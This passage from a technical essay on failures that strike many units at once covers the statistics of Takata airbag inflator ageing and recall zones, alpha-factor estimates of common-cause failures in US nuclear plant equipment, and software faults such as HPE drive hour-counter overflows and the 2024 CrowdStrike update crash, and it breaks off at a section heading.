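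With *k* = 4, a fleet in which 2% of inflators are defective and η is 10 years has nearly the same ratio as one in which all are defective and η is 26.6 years. The table gives the expected ruptures per 10,000 inflators fired at each age.

| Age in years | 2% defective, η = 10 | All defective, η = 26.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 12.1 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 67 | 82 |
| 10 | 126 | 198 |
| 15 | 199 | 963 |
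| 20 | 200 | 2,739 |

An analyst would have to fire about 3.5 million five-year-old inflators before the expected gap reached two standard deviations, even if *k* were already known. With ten-year-old inflators, 10,000 would be plenty. By then, a regulator who had believed the 2% figure would have left an ageing fleet on the road for five more years.

Dissecting inflators that have not failed can show sooner whether only some are defective or all are ageing. If only 2% are defective, the other 98% should look sound inside, but if all are ageing, most should show some damage long before they can rupture. The dissected Takata inflators had normal moisture levels in their first years, but later many were above specification, and the levels kept rising. The propellant wafers also swelled as pores formed, and technicians could measure the swelling with a CT scan without opening the inflator.

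Test firings can also reveal damage well short of a rupture, because damaged propellant raises the pressure inside the inflator. Pressure normally peaks at around 40 megapascals, but damaged propellant can push it to 80–100. General Motors petitioned NHTSA to treat the defect in its inflators as inconsequential. According to ClickOnDetroit, the agency pointed to abnormally high pressures in tests and argued that GM's inflators had a "similar, if not identical, degradation continuum" to others that had exploded.

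This evidence favours a fault throughout the design, but it does not prove that *p* is exactly 1. Blomquist notes that even in the hottest and most humid places, high pressures appeared only in units that seemed to have the worst protection against moisture. This could mean that only a fraction of the inflators were defective, or that all of them took in moisture and the leakiest were years ahead of the rest. He argues that all units of the design must count as susceptible because nobody can tell whether a particular installed inflator is safe. That is a sound rule for a recall, even if *p* is less than 1.

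Accelerated ageing can also help predict future failures, provided that it reproduces the right mechanism. Laboratories dampened propellant and cycled it between just above freezing and 70–90 °C, and pores appeared after several cycles. Standard environmental tests had missed the fault because their hot phase dried the propellant and their cold phase drew in very dry air. Orbital ATK insisted on establishing the cause before starting long ageing trials, because a trial could match a few field results and still be wrong for the rest of the fleet.

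### Turning climate into a recall schedule

Inflators in hot places showed early how those in cooler places might age. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Honda hired, simulated how moisture moved in and out of an inflator in hundreds of cities. It calculated how many years the cumulative movement would take to reach 8% of the main propellant's weight, the point at which laboratory samples began to burn abnormally. The model gave 8.3 years for Miami and 9.0 for Houston, and in test records from the most humid region, ruptures first appeared in year nine. The agreement is weaker for inflators from an earlier period, when Takata's specification allowed more moisture at the start, because the model gave 6.4 and 7.6 years for those.

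NHTSA divided the country into three zones and listed the model years that Takata had to include in its May 2016 defect filing.

| Zone | Modelled years to rupture risk | Example cities | Model years filed in May 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, hot and humid | 6–9 | Miami 8.3, Houston 9.0 | 2011 and older |
| B, less so | 10–15 | Phoenix 11.8, Washington 12.6 | 2008 and older |
| C, least | 15–25 | Detroit 14.5, Denver 19.1 | 2004 and older |

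Detroit falls slightly short of the range for its zone. The cut-offs brought each zone's cars into the recall one to three years before the earliest modelled risk. Later filings added newer cars, and the December 2018 filing added all that remained.

The recalls that Orbital ATK studied covered about 23 million inflators. The total reached 43 million by November 2017, according to Insurance Journal (2017), and about 56 million by December 2019, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2020). It is now about 67 million. Much of this growth followed the schedule rather than the discovery of new bad lots.

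Some car makers ran short of parts and temporarily fitted new inflators of the same defective type. That makes sense only if *k* is above 1, which means new inflators are safer than old ones. These temporary parts had to be replaced later, and the last scheduled filing, in December 2019, covered them.

### Missing reports and missing inflators

Field ruptures enter the data only if someone recognises and reports them. If a fraction *r* of ruptures is reported, the observed proportion is *r* · *p* · G(*t*), and an analyst cannot tell from the counts alone whether reporting is poor or the defective fraction *p* is small.

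Changes in reporting also distort the shape. In the example with every inflator defective, the rupture probability rises about 16-fold (2⁴) between ages five and ten. If people report a quarter of ruptures at age five and, after years of publicity, all of them at age ten, the observed rise is about 64-fold (2⁶). The analyst would then estimate *k* as 6 instead of 4 and conclude that the inflators deteriorate faster than they do.

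Test firings avoid this problem, but their results depend on which inflators are returned. By November 2014, owners had brought in only about 6% of the recalled cars. If 80% of the tested inflators come from a zone where 8% fail, and the rest from a zone where 2% fail, the failure rate in testing is 6.8%. If only 20% of the fleet is in the first zone, the fleet's failure rate is 3.2%. An analyst can correct for this by estimating the failure rate for each combination of age, zone and car model, and weighting each rate by the number of cars in that group.

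Weighting does not help if the cars that never come back differ from the rest. According to ClubAlfa's *Takata, millions of "ticking timebombs" are still on US roads*, the trustee of Takata's compensation fund believes that many of these cars have changed hands several times and that their drivers are disproportionately young, elderly or poor. If the cars also spend more time parked in the sun, tests on returned inflators understate the risk in the cars that never came back. Takata's test file also recorded the state where a garage repaired the car, so a car that spent ten years in Florida before moving to Michigan could count as a Michigan car. Such errors usually make the difference in risk between climates look smaller than it is.

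Incomplete records also obscure which inflators need replacing and how many remain. Toyota's 2013 recall missed some affected inflators because the supplier's serial numbers were incomplete. *40 Percent of Vehicles with Takata Airbags in Canada Have Yet to Be Repaired* (Bouchard) reports that about 3.2 million of 7.9 million affected vehicles count as unrepaired. Transport Canada thinks that figure is far too high, because manufacturers rely on old registrations and many of the cars may have been scrapped. Dividing the number of ruptures by a total that includes scrapped cars would underestimate the failure rate.

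### The recall in 2026

More than 5 million vehicles in the United States still had defective Takata airbags in February 2026, according to CARFAX data in *225,000 More Vehicles Receive "Do Not Drive" Warning for Takata Airbags* (2026). NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths in the country, up from the 13 that Insurance Journal reported in 2017, and counts at least 400 alleged injuries.

All 28 deaths involved inflators without a drying agent. This could be because the drying agent prevents the damage or because it only delays it. The car makers' coalition told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would run 10,000 tests on more than 1,500 inflators with the drying agent. Northrop Grumman (2022) later modelled the age at which such inflators would reach a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in Miami. In the example with every inflator defective, the risk reaches that level at 2.7 years, although half the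 inflators are still safe at 24 years.

In November 2026 Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.6 million vehicles whose inflators contain a drying agent. The Business Times' *Honda, Toyota recall 1.6 million vehicles over Takata airbag rupture risk* reports that none of the inflators had ruptured. Honda had found signs of possible propellant damage through long-term monitoring, and its recall covers the 14 states and territories of Zone A.

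## Pumps and diesel generators in US nuclear plants: counting failures that happen together

Operators of nuclear plants need to know how often several of their backup pumps or diesel generators will be out of action at once. No single plant has enough of these events to tell, so analysts pool the records of all US plants and estimate what fraction of failure events disable more than one pump or generator.

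Analysts' main source is the NRC's common-cause database, which goes back to 1980 and groups events by system, type of component and failure mode, such as a pump failing to start or stopping after it starts. The database also includes counts of single failures, because analysts need both to calculate the fraction of failures that are common-cause.

### A failed coupling at the Hatch plant

In July 2008, Southern Nuclear noticed high vibration during a 24-hour test of an emergency diesel generator at its Edwin I. Hatch plant in Georgia. According to an NRC press release, workers stopped the machine and discovered that the coupling between the engine and the generator had failed. (This coupling is a machine part, unrelated to coupling factors.) Routine maintenance inspections had found cracks in it, and NRC faulted the company for failing to identify and correct them in its *Final Significance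 Determination of White Finding and Notice of Violation*. A White finding has low to moderate importance to safety. Southern Nuclear wrote in its *Reply to a Notice of Violation* that it had largely agreed with the facts but had calculated a Green finding, one grade lower.

Only one diesel failed, but the event still appears to have entered the common-cause database. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, lists the coding of a diesel event numbered 366-2008-0421. He does not name the plant, but 366 is the docket number of Hatch's second reactor, and the year and the cause match, so it is very probably this one. The coding is:

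- Cause code: HM, for inadequate maintenance.
- Group: five diesel generators.
- Degradation: 1 for the diesel that failed and 0.1 for each of the other four.
- Timing factor: 1, so the analyst treated the failures as close together in time.
- Shared-cause factor: 1, so the analyst was sure that the cause was shared.

A degradation value of 0.1 treats a diesel as having a 10% chance of having failed from the same fault. The analyst can then work out an impact vector, the probabilities that exactly one, two, three or more units failed:

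- one diesel: 0.9⁴ = 0.6561
- two: 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.2916
- three: 6 × 0.1² × 0.9² = 0.0486
- four: 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0036
- all five: 0.1⁴ = 0.0001

One broken diesel therefore counts as about a third of a multiple failure.

Nearly every entry in this record depends on someone's judgement. The 0.1, for example, is an opinion about four machines that had not failed. An analyst who doubts that two failures share a cause sets the shared-cause factor below 1, which splits the event between double and single failures. With a factor of 0.5, two failed pumps add 0.5 to the count of double failures and 1 to the count of single failures, because half of the event is treated as two separate failures. A timing factor below 1 splits the event in the same way when the failures are further apart in time.

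The cause code can be just as uncertain. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, repeat an example from the database's coding manual in which a pump fails because of high humidity. Maintenance staff had not sealed the pump's control cabinet properly, and a steam leak then filled the room with moisture. An analyst could blame the environment or the maintenance, but the database accepts only one cause. This is usually the proximate cause, the condition most easily identified as leading to the failure, which here is the humidity.

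Coupling factors have their own code. Degonish's table omits it, but maintenance would be a natural choice for Hatch if one inspection routine let cracks pass on all five diesels. A shared design of mechanical coupling would be another. The cause code does not determine which coupling factor applies. Wishart and colleagues report that, across 434 events from 1997 to 2020, most causes occurred with several coupling factors and most coupling factors with several causes.

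### Mapping an event to a group of another size

Many plants have only two diesels in a group. To apply the Hatch event to such a plant, analysts consider what would have happened with only two of the five diesels. Five diesels make ten pairs. Four pairs contain the diesel that failed, and the other diesel in each of those pairs has a 10% chance of having failed too. In the remaining six pairs, each diesel has a 10% chance of having failed, so the chance that both did is 1%.

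- both failed: (4 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.01) ÷ 10 = 0.046
- exactly one failed: (4 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.18) ÷ 10 = 0.468

The remaining 0.486 is the chance that a random pair would have missed the fault altogether, and it drops out of the count.

Mapping an event from a smaller group to a larger one requires an assumption. From 2006 to 2020, the database has only one shared event in which diesels failed to start, in a group of two. For a plant with four diesels, analysts have to guess whether the same cause would have disabled the other two. They assign each extra diesel a probability ρ (rho) of also failing, currently set at 0.5. The event then counts as 0.25 of a double failure, 0.5 of a triple and 0.25 of a quadruple.

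The recommended ρ used to be 0.85. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) reports that an analysis for the 2003 update found that value very conservative. At 0.85, the same event would count as 0.72 of a quadruple failure, and the published estimate for losing all four diesels would roughly double. The estimate depends heavily on ρ because no plant in the data lost four diesels at once in this way.

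Counts of single failures also need adjusting for group size, because a group of five diesels has more of them than a group of two. The published totals are consistent with multiplying the count of single failures by the size of the target group and dividing by the average size of the groups that had shared events. For diesels that stop while running, the three shared events came from groups of five, two and three, an average of 3.33. The 181.6 single failures therefore become 109 for a group of two. (Counts can be fractional because they include partial events.) The adjustment is fragile because the average depends on only three events. If one of them had happened at a plant with more diesels, the adjusted count of single failures for the whole country would have been lower.

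### From counts to an alpha factor

The alpha factor for *k* units is the fraction of failure events in which exactly *k* units fail from the same cause. For a group of *m* units it is

α_*k* = *n*_*k* ÷ Σ *n*_*j*

where *n*_*k* is the number of events with exactly *k* failures and the sum runs from *j* = 1 to *m*. Take a group of two pumps with 97 single failures and 3 double failures. There were 100 events, so α₁ is 0.97 and α₂ is 0.03.

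This fraction of events differs from the beta factor, which is the fraction of a unit's failures that are shared. The same record contains 97 + 2 × 3 = 103 pump failures, of which six, or 5.8%, were shared.

Three double failures are not much evidence, so analysts combine the counts with a prior distribution, which describes what they expected before seeing them. Suitable priors for a set of fractions that add up to 1 come from the Dirichlet family. Each fraction has a parameter *A*_*k*, which works like the imaginary failures in the shrinkage formula for hard drives. The new mean is

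(*A*_*k* + *n*_*k*) ÷ Σ (*A*_*j* + *n*_*j*)

With only two fractions, the Dirichlet distribution is the same as the beta distribution.

Ma and Kvarfordt's general prior for a group of two is equivalent to having already observed 22.4 single failures and 0.469 double failures, so its mean for α₂ is 2.05%. Adding the 97 single failures and 3 double failures raises the mean to 3.469 ÷ 122.87, or 2.8%. The 90% interval is about 0.9% to 5.6%, so α₂ is still uncertain by a factor of six after 100 events.

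The Hatch event enters the same calculation. Together with the two other shared events in which diesels stopped running, it gives 1.379 double failures and 1.135 single ones, on top of the 109 adjusted singles. With the prior, α₂ is

(0.469 + 1.379) ÷ (22.869 + 109 + 1.135 + 1.379) = 0.0138, or 1.38%

If the analyst had coded the four surviving diesels at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the national estimate would be 1.60%, so one person's judgment of four machines at one plant can change it by a sixth.

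### Why the testing scheme matters

Analysts must convert α₂, which is a fraction of events, into a probability before they can use it in a risk model. The conversion depends on how the plant tests its pumps. Staff either test the whole group together (non-staggered testing) or test one pump at a time, in turn, and check the others straight away if one fails (staggered testing).

Suppose each pump fails on 1% of demands, as in the earlier example, and testing has produced the 97 single and 3 double failures.

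| | Both pumps tested together | Pumps tested in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 5,150 of both pumps | 10,000 of one pump |
| Failure rate of one pump | 103 ÷ 10,300 = 1% | 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1% |
| Shared failure of both | 3 ÷ 5,150 = 0.058% | 3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.030% |

In the staggered case, each of the 100 events began with one pump failing its scheduled test, and in three of them the follow-up check found that the other pump had failed too. A shared fault can be found on either pump's turn, so each round of tests has two chances to find it but only one chance to find a fault in a single pump. Staggered testing therefore makes double failures look twice as common, relative to single failures, as they really are, and the formula has to correct for this.

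In a group of *m* units, let *Q*_t be the total failure probability of one unit and *Q*_*k* the probability that a particular set of *k* units fails from a shared cause. C(*m* − 1, *k* − 1) is the number of ways to choose a unit's *k* − 1 partners from the other *m* − 1 units.

- staggered: *Q*_*k* = α_*k* × *Q*_t ÷ C(*m* − 1, *k* − 1)
- non-staggered: *Q*_*k* = *k* × α_*k* × *Q*_t ÷ (C(*m* − 1, *k* − 1) × α_t), where α_t = Σ *j* α_*j*

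For the two pumps, C is 1 and α_t is 0.97 + 2 × 0.03 = 1.03. The formulas give 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.030% with staggered testing and 2 × 0.03 × 0.01 ÷ 1.03 = 0.058% without, the same as the direct count. Including the chance of two separate failures raises the probability of losing both pumps to about 0.039% and 0.067%, respectively. With fully independent pumps it would be 0.01%.

Some plants test their pumps at staggered times but do not check the others when one fails. A shared fault can then appear in two reports weeks apart, which are counted as one event only if someone connects them.

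Degonish points out that the industry's data generally do not record whether an event came from staggered or non-staggered testing. He treats diesel events as coming from staggered testing with follow-up, because plant operating rules require checks on the remaining diesel within 24 hours of finding one inoperable. For most other equipment, he recommends treating the published alpha factors as based on non-staggered testing. However, Ma and Kvarfordt's tables convert an α₂ of 1.08% into a beta factor of exactly 1.08%, which is correct only for staggered testing.

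His paper concludes that the choice makes little difference to the final probabilities for diesels, but that conclusion seems to come from a slip. The non-staggered figures in his results table leave out the factor *k* from his formula. For diesels failing to start, the table gives a shared-failure probability of 1.9 in 100,000 under either scheme. With the factor restored, the non-staggered figure is 3.8 in 100,000, and the single and shared parts again add up to the diesel's total failure probability. The two schemes then differ by a factor of two, as they do for the pumps.

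### What the records show for pumps and other equipment

*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an α₂ of 1.07% for two motor-driven pumps failing to start, which means that about one start failure in 93 disables both pumps. Ma and Kvarfordt's table gives 1.08%. The 1.07% estimate comes from four shared events and about 340 single failures between 2006 and 2020, and its 90% interval is 0.17% to 2.6%.

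Ma and Kvarfordt list very different factors for other equipment.

| Equipment and failure, in a group of two | α₂ |
|---|---|
| Diesel generators failing to start | 0.83% |
| Diesel generators failing to run | 1.38% |
| Auxiliary feedwater motor-driven pumps failing to start | 3.65% |
| Service water strainers plugging | 7.0% |
| Travelling screens plugging in extreme conditions | 15.3% |

Travelling screens are moving filters that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. Several screens can filter water from the same river or sea, so a single mass of weed or ice can block more than one.

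A single prior for all these components fits poorly, so Idaho National Laboratory has developed separate ones for pumps, valves, strainers, generators and everything else. Ma and colleagues report that the prior means for pumps and generators are 40–70% below the general prior, those for valves are 20–100% above it, and those for strainers are two to three times as high. Adding real data reduces these differences, but the estimates for pumps and generators are still 10–70% lower than before. Earlier models had assigned to pumps some of the risk that came from other equipment, such as strainers.

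### Fewer failures, weaker estimates

Shared failures have become much rarer. Ma and Kvarfordt count them by period, with a separate column for complete events, in which every unit in the group fails outright and at nearly the same time.

| Period | All shared events | Per year | Complete events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 |
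| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 | 13 | 3.3 | 2 |

The last period covers only four years, but the yearly rate of shared failures still fell by nine-tenths. Shared failures also became rarer as a fraction of all failure events. The mean of the general prior for two units was 4.07% with data from 1991 to 2005 and 2.05% with data from 1997 to 2015. The counts do not show how much of the decline is due to better maintenance and how much, if any, to changes in reporting.

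The decline in common-cause failures is good for the plants but makes α harder to estimate. The 2003 update left out everything before 1985 because the early years had many more events, and later updates moved the start to 1991 and then 1997. The 2020 update uses only the most recent 15 years. Each change made the data more representative of today's plants but left fewer events to analyse.

With so few events, the prior largely determines the estimate, as a correction to the 2020 figures showed. Most US pressurised-water reactors have only one turbine-driven auxiliary feedwater pump, so they cannot have two fail together. The original analysis included these reactors anyway and found 60 single start failures, no shared ones and an α₂ of 0.57%. The corrected version kept only the five reactors with two or more such pumps. They had no start failures of either kind, so α₂ rose to 2.05%, the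 value of the prior.

The prior also partly overlaps with the evidence used to update it. It uses events from 1997 to 2015, and analysts update it with events from 2006 to 2020, so ten years of data appear in both.

It is also hard to tell whether the rate of complete events is still falling. Idaho National Laboratory's *Emergency Diesel Generator Insights 2002 Update* (2003) noted that complete diesel events were so rare that it would take many years without one to show a significant decrease. The same now applies to all equipment combined. At the recent rate of one complete event every two years, five years without one would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so it would take six such years to show a further fall at the usual 5% level.

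Ma and colleagues call the shortage of events one of the biggest problems for future estimates and say the field may need a new method. Partial events, like the one at Hatch, help make up for the shortage, but they also make the results depend more on the degradation values that analysts assign.

### The dispute over cause-specific factors

The NRC also uses alpha factors to judge how serious a deficiency at a plant was, and the industry has objected to this use. If a plant's diesel generator fails because of poor maintenance, an NRC assessment that uses the general factor holds the operator responsible for the chance of a shared failure from every cause, including design errors and floods that had nothing to do with the event.

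The NRC and Idaho National Laboratory responded by developing a separate alpha factor for each of five groups of causes: component, design, environment, human and other. Each factor uses the same formula but counts only events from its group. If 10 of the 100 pump events in the earlier example had environmental causes and two of those 10 were double failures, the environmental α₂ is 20%. The other 90 events include one double failure, so their α₂ is 1.1%. Weighting each factor by its share of events gives the general α₂ of 3% (0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1.1%).

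For two pumps failing to start, Ma and colleagues give factors of 3.47% for environmental causes, 1.94% for human error and 1.52% for design, compared with the general factor of 1.07%. The factors for the other two groups are lower. An operator whose maintenance staff made a mistake with a pump would therefore get a worse assessment with the human-error factor, which is 1.8 times the general one.

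Even so, Ma and colleagues recommend against using the cause-specific factors for now. The five groups often do not match the deficiency that the NRC is assessing, and the estimates are more uncertain because they combine data from dissimilar components and failure modes. For example, a clogged intake screen and a pump in an overheated room both count as environmental, although the screen's data may not apply to the pump. Ma and colleagues prefer alpha factors that use the component-specific priors, and they plan no further research on the causal method.

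The industry's objection is right in principle, because the chance of a shared failure clearly depends on the cause. But there were only four shared events in which pumps failed to start, so at least one of the five causes has none. Splitting the data by cause removes irrelevant causes but leaves too few events to estimate each factor.

Wishart and colleagues work for the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, and for the reactor maker Westinghouse. They agree that credible factors for each cause would make the NRC's assessments fairer, but they find serious faults in the present ones:

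- The records contradict each other. In one case the database gives a construction or installation error as the cause of a shared event, and an inadequate procedure as the cause of both failures that make it up. The same event therefore belongs to the design group in one record and the human group in the other.
- Failures with an unknown cause look unusually safe, with two shared events against about 438 single ones. Wishart and colleagues suspect that this comes from the coding, since analysts may look harder for a cause when several units fail.
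- Extreme environmental stress has 21 shared events against about 64 single ones, and an α₂ of about 22%. Wishart and colleagues argue that these are not random failures. If debris blocks the water intake and trips the reactor, a risk model should treat the blocked strainers as a consequence of the debris.
- About a quarter of the estimates have an error factor above 20, and 5% have one above 10,000. The error factor is commonly the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, so at 20 the true value could easily be many times the central estimate.

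They would drop every estimate with an error factor above 20 and ask experts for a replacement where a model needs one. They also suggest letting analysts split an event between causes, for instance by assigning half to wear and half to the maintenance that should have caught it. That would suit the Hatch coupling, but someone would have to reread every report in the database, including those on single failures.

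### Failures shared between reactors, and the 2026 update

Many sites have two or more reactors, and a flood, a supplier or a maintenance team can affect equipment at all of them. The database collects failures shared within a single reactor, but some risk models use its alpha factors for diesels or service water pumps at different reactors. Ma and colleagues raise the concern that this overstates the risk, because the coupling between equipment at different reactors is probably weaker than between equipment at the same one.

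The objection also applies to mapping. An analyst who combines two diesels at each of two reactors into a group of four has to assume a value for ρ, the chance that a cause that disables one pair also reaches each of the other diesels. A ρ of 0.5 may be reasonable for a third diesel in the same building but too high for one at the neighbouring reactor.

A search that looks at one reactor at a time can miss two related failures at different reactors. Hatch shows that the boundary between reactors is not always clear. The NRC later wrote that the coupling failure there "affected both units". In its press release, the NRC counted two diesels for each reactor, so if the database entry is for Hatch, its group of five must include diesels from both.

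Idaho National Laboratory plans a limited study that will search for shared failures across whole sites. It will cover diesel generators, service water pumps, strainers and travelling screens, and will produce separate alpha factors for failures that affect more than one reactor. In July 2026, Ma and colleagues had no results to report from this study or from a separate study of digital control systems.

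At that time Idaho National Laboratory had also not yet done the next general update, which will use data from 2011 to 2025 and the component-specific priors. It planned to do the update during 2026, once the industry's 2025 data were available. The laboratory's results page, *CCF Parameter Estimates*, lists the 2020 figures as current but was last reviewed in May 2024, so it is unclear whether the update has come out since. If shared events have continued at the recent rate of 3.3 a year, the new 15-year period will contain about 90 of them, a little over half as many as the previous period.

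## Drive firmware and the CrowdStrike update: software that stopped every unit at once

The nuclear records contain few shared failures, but analysts can at least count them. A software fault is present in every copy of a program, yet the fleet may have no recorded failures until something triggers it. The trigger can be a counter that reaches its limit inside each unit, or a new file that reaches every unit within the same hour.

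### Counters that reach their limit

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE, 2019), which sells servers and the solid-state drives inside them, warned in a customer bulletin that certain drives would fail after 32,768 hours of operation, or 3 years, 270 days and 8 hours. Owners could prevent this only by installing new firmware, the program built into the drive. After the failure, nobody could recover the drive or its data. The bulletin lists 20 products, with capacities from 400 GB to 15.3 TB. Comparing their failure rates would not have exposed the fault, because all 20 had it.

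The number points to a likely cause. Programs often store a whole number in 16 binary digits, or bits. If one bit records the sign, 15 are left for the size, and the largest number that fits is

2^15 − 1 = 32,767

A signed 16-bit counter that adds one for every hour of operation reaches its maximum after 32,767 hours. An hour later it overflows, and in the usual format the value jumps to −32,768. Firmware that has no provision for a negative age may then behave unpredictably. Electronic Design considers a 16-bit value the probable cause, but HPE gave no details. When The Register asked the company about the cause for *Gospel according to HPE* (2019), its statement mentioned only a firmware defect that a supplier had reported on 15 November, four days before the bulletin.

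The Boeing 787 had a similar fault in its generator control units. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described it in an airworthiness directive, a binding order to aircraft operators, in the Federal Register (2015). A software counter in each unit overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, which put the unit into failsafe mode. If the four main units had started at the same time, all four would enter failsafe mode together, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power in any phase of flight. Boeing had found the problem in laboratory testing.

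The figure of 248 days fits a signed 32-bit counter that adds one every hundredth of a second:

- 2^31 = 2,147,483,648 hundredths of a second
- ÷ 100 = 21,474,836 seconds
- ÷ 86,400 = 248.55 days

The directive does not give the counter's size, but Haworth (2015) pointed out the same match in *Stupid Software Errors*, a post to a system-safety mailing list. In *HPE SAS Solid State Drives*, Ytti (2019) reported the same limit in network equipment, where optical modules from many vendors had a fault after 2^31 hundredths of a second because the vendors had used the same microcontroller. A buyer who mixed brands to avoid shared failures could still have ended up with the same program in every module.

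The number of hours at which drives fail may suggest the wrong cause. In February 2020 a supplier told HPE about a separate fault that made drives fail at 40,000 hours, which is not a power of two. According to Dell, which sold the same drives and is quoted in The Stack, the firmware kept a log in a circular buffer, a block of memory that is reused from the start once full, and a safety check set the highest permitted position one too low. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology discussion site, had suspected another counter because 2^57 nanoseconds is 40,032 hours, but 57 bits is an odd size for a counter. BugZero, a database of product defects, lists a third HPE notice, for drives whose data may become inaccessible at 70,000 hours.

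### Why three years without a failure prove so little

Suppose a company has run 10,000 of the 32,768-hour drives for three years without losing one. Its exposure is

*T* = 10,000 × 3 × 8,760 = 262.8 million drive-hours

As with the Backblaze drives, the 95% upper bound after a record with no failures is about 3/*T*. It is the failure rate λ at which the Poisson chance of such a record, e^(−λ*T*), falls to 5%:

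e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ *T* = 2.996 ÷ *T*, or about 3/*T*

For this fleet the bound is 3 ÷ 262,800,000, or about 1.1 in 100 million per hour. At that rate the company would lose about one of its 10,000 drives a year. The bound implies an average of at most 0.74 failures in the 6,488 hours before the drives reach the limit, when all 10,000 fail.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes a constant failure rate. Under that assumption every drive-hour is equally good evidence, so 10,000 drives running for three years count the same as 30,000 drives running for one. But those hours give no evidence about a counter fault, because none of them comes after the limit. A single drive that had run for four years would have revealed more than the whole fleet did in three. A larger fleet makes the bound more misleading, because with a million drives it would be 100 times lower even though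 all of them would still fail.

The Takata inflators also became more dangerous with age, but technicians could measure the damage years before most of them could burst. A drive at 32,767 hours may have no damage at all, and the usual ways to age hardware quickly, heat and vibration, do not make its hour counter run faster. Engineers can instead find the fault by reading the code, or by setting the counter just below its maximum and letting it overflow.

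Once the limit is known, though, the failures are unusually easy to predict. HPE's new firmware for 12 of the 20 products was not due until the week of 9 December 2019, but the company told owners that these drives could safely wait because they would not reach 32,768 hours before then.

### Drives that enter service together

Server owners protect data by combining drives into a redundant array, which spreads the data so that the array survives the loss of one or two drives. When a drive fails, a technician replaces it and the array rebuilds the missing data from the others. This works if the remaining drives last until the rebuild finishes.

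In a mirrored pair, each drive holds a full copy of the data. If one fails and the rebuild takes 24 hours, the second would fail during the rebuild about once in 3.7 million times, at the upper-bound failure rate of 1.1 in 100 million per hour. But people usually build an array with drives from one delivery and switch them all on together. Their counters then differ by less than an hour, so the second drive fails before the rebuild can finish. HPE warned that drives put into service at the same time "will likely fail nearly simultaneously", and that even owners of redundant arrays would lose data if more drives failed than the array could tolerate.

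Hacker News probably suffered this failure in July 2022. Its main server failed, and the standby server that had taken over failed about six hours later. The site was down for 7 hours and 45 minutes while staff restored it from a backup. When someone remarked that a double disk failure is improbable, a user called davedunkin replied that it is "not even improbable" when the disks are of the same kind and bought together. Another user in the same discussion guessed that the drives had reached 40,000 hours. The hosting firm checked its records and put their age at between 39,984 and 40,032 hours.

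For comparison, if drives fail independently at 1% a year, a given drive has about a 1 in 146,000 chance of failing in any particular six hours. The site's moderator also argued that wear was an unlikely explanation, because the main server had written far more data than the standby, so its drives should have worn out well before the standby's. The two servers had, however, started at the same time. A fix for the firmware fault had been available since 2020. The fault is a likely cause, but nobody appears to have examined the dead drives' firmware to confirm it.

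### How the CrowdStrike update crashed Windows

CrowdStrike, a US security company, sells a program called Falcon that monitors customers' computers for signs of an attack. Each computer runs a part of Falcon called the sensor. On Windows, the sensor includes a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an unhandled error stops the whole computer.

CrowdStrike updated its sensor in two ways, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It released new versions of the sensor's code first to its own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. It sent out detection rules as configuration data, without these stages, to keep up with new attacks. Customers who stayed on an older version of the sensor received the new rules just as quickly.

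CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a sequence that began in February 2024:

1. Version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a new template for rules about messages between programs. A definitions file gave the template 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. No step in the build process compared the two numbers.
2. In the automated tests, field 21 always contained a wildcard, a criterion that matches anything, so the sensor did not have to read a 21st value. The first four rules that CrowdStrike released with the template, in March and April, also had a wildcard there and worked normally.
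3. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a specific criterion in field 21. Its validation program checked the rules against the definitions file, which allowed 21 fields, and passed them.
4. The next time Windows notified the sensor of a message between programs, the sensor tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20. The code did not check the length of the list, so it read memory beyond the end.
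5. Windows treats an invalid read in the kernel as a fatal error, and the computer crashed.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed, for which Microsoft published manual repair instructions. On 29 July, ten days after the release, CrowdStrike counted about 99% as many Windows sensors online as before the update, which is within the normal weekly variation.

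This shared fault was easy to see because many healthy machines were available for comparison. Macs and Linux computers kept running, as did Windows computers that lacked Falcon, had a sensor older than 7.11, or were offline during those 78 minutes. The memory record that Windows saves in a crash showed the logical cause, an invalid read by CrowdStrike's driver.

The clean record before 19 July was weak evidence that the next rule would be safe, although CrowdStrike cites the earlier rules' success as one reason it trusted the new ones. If 8.5 million machines had run the template without a crash since 5 March, when the first rule went out, they would have logged about 28 billion machine-hours, and the 3/*T* bound would be about 1 in 9 billion per hour. But the machines would have spent all those hours running the same few rules. The number of rules released, four, is a better measure of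 exposure. If each rule has a probability *q* of crashing the sensor, the probability of four successes in a row is (1 − *q*)^4. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on *q* of 53%. (The 3/*T* shortcut doesn't work for such a small number.) The record was therefore compatible with about an even chance that the next rule would cause a crash.

### What CrowdStrike changed

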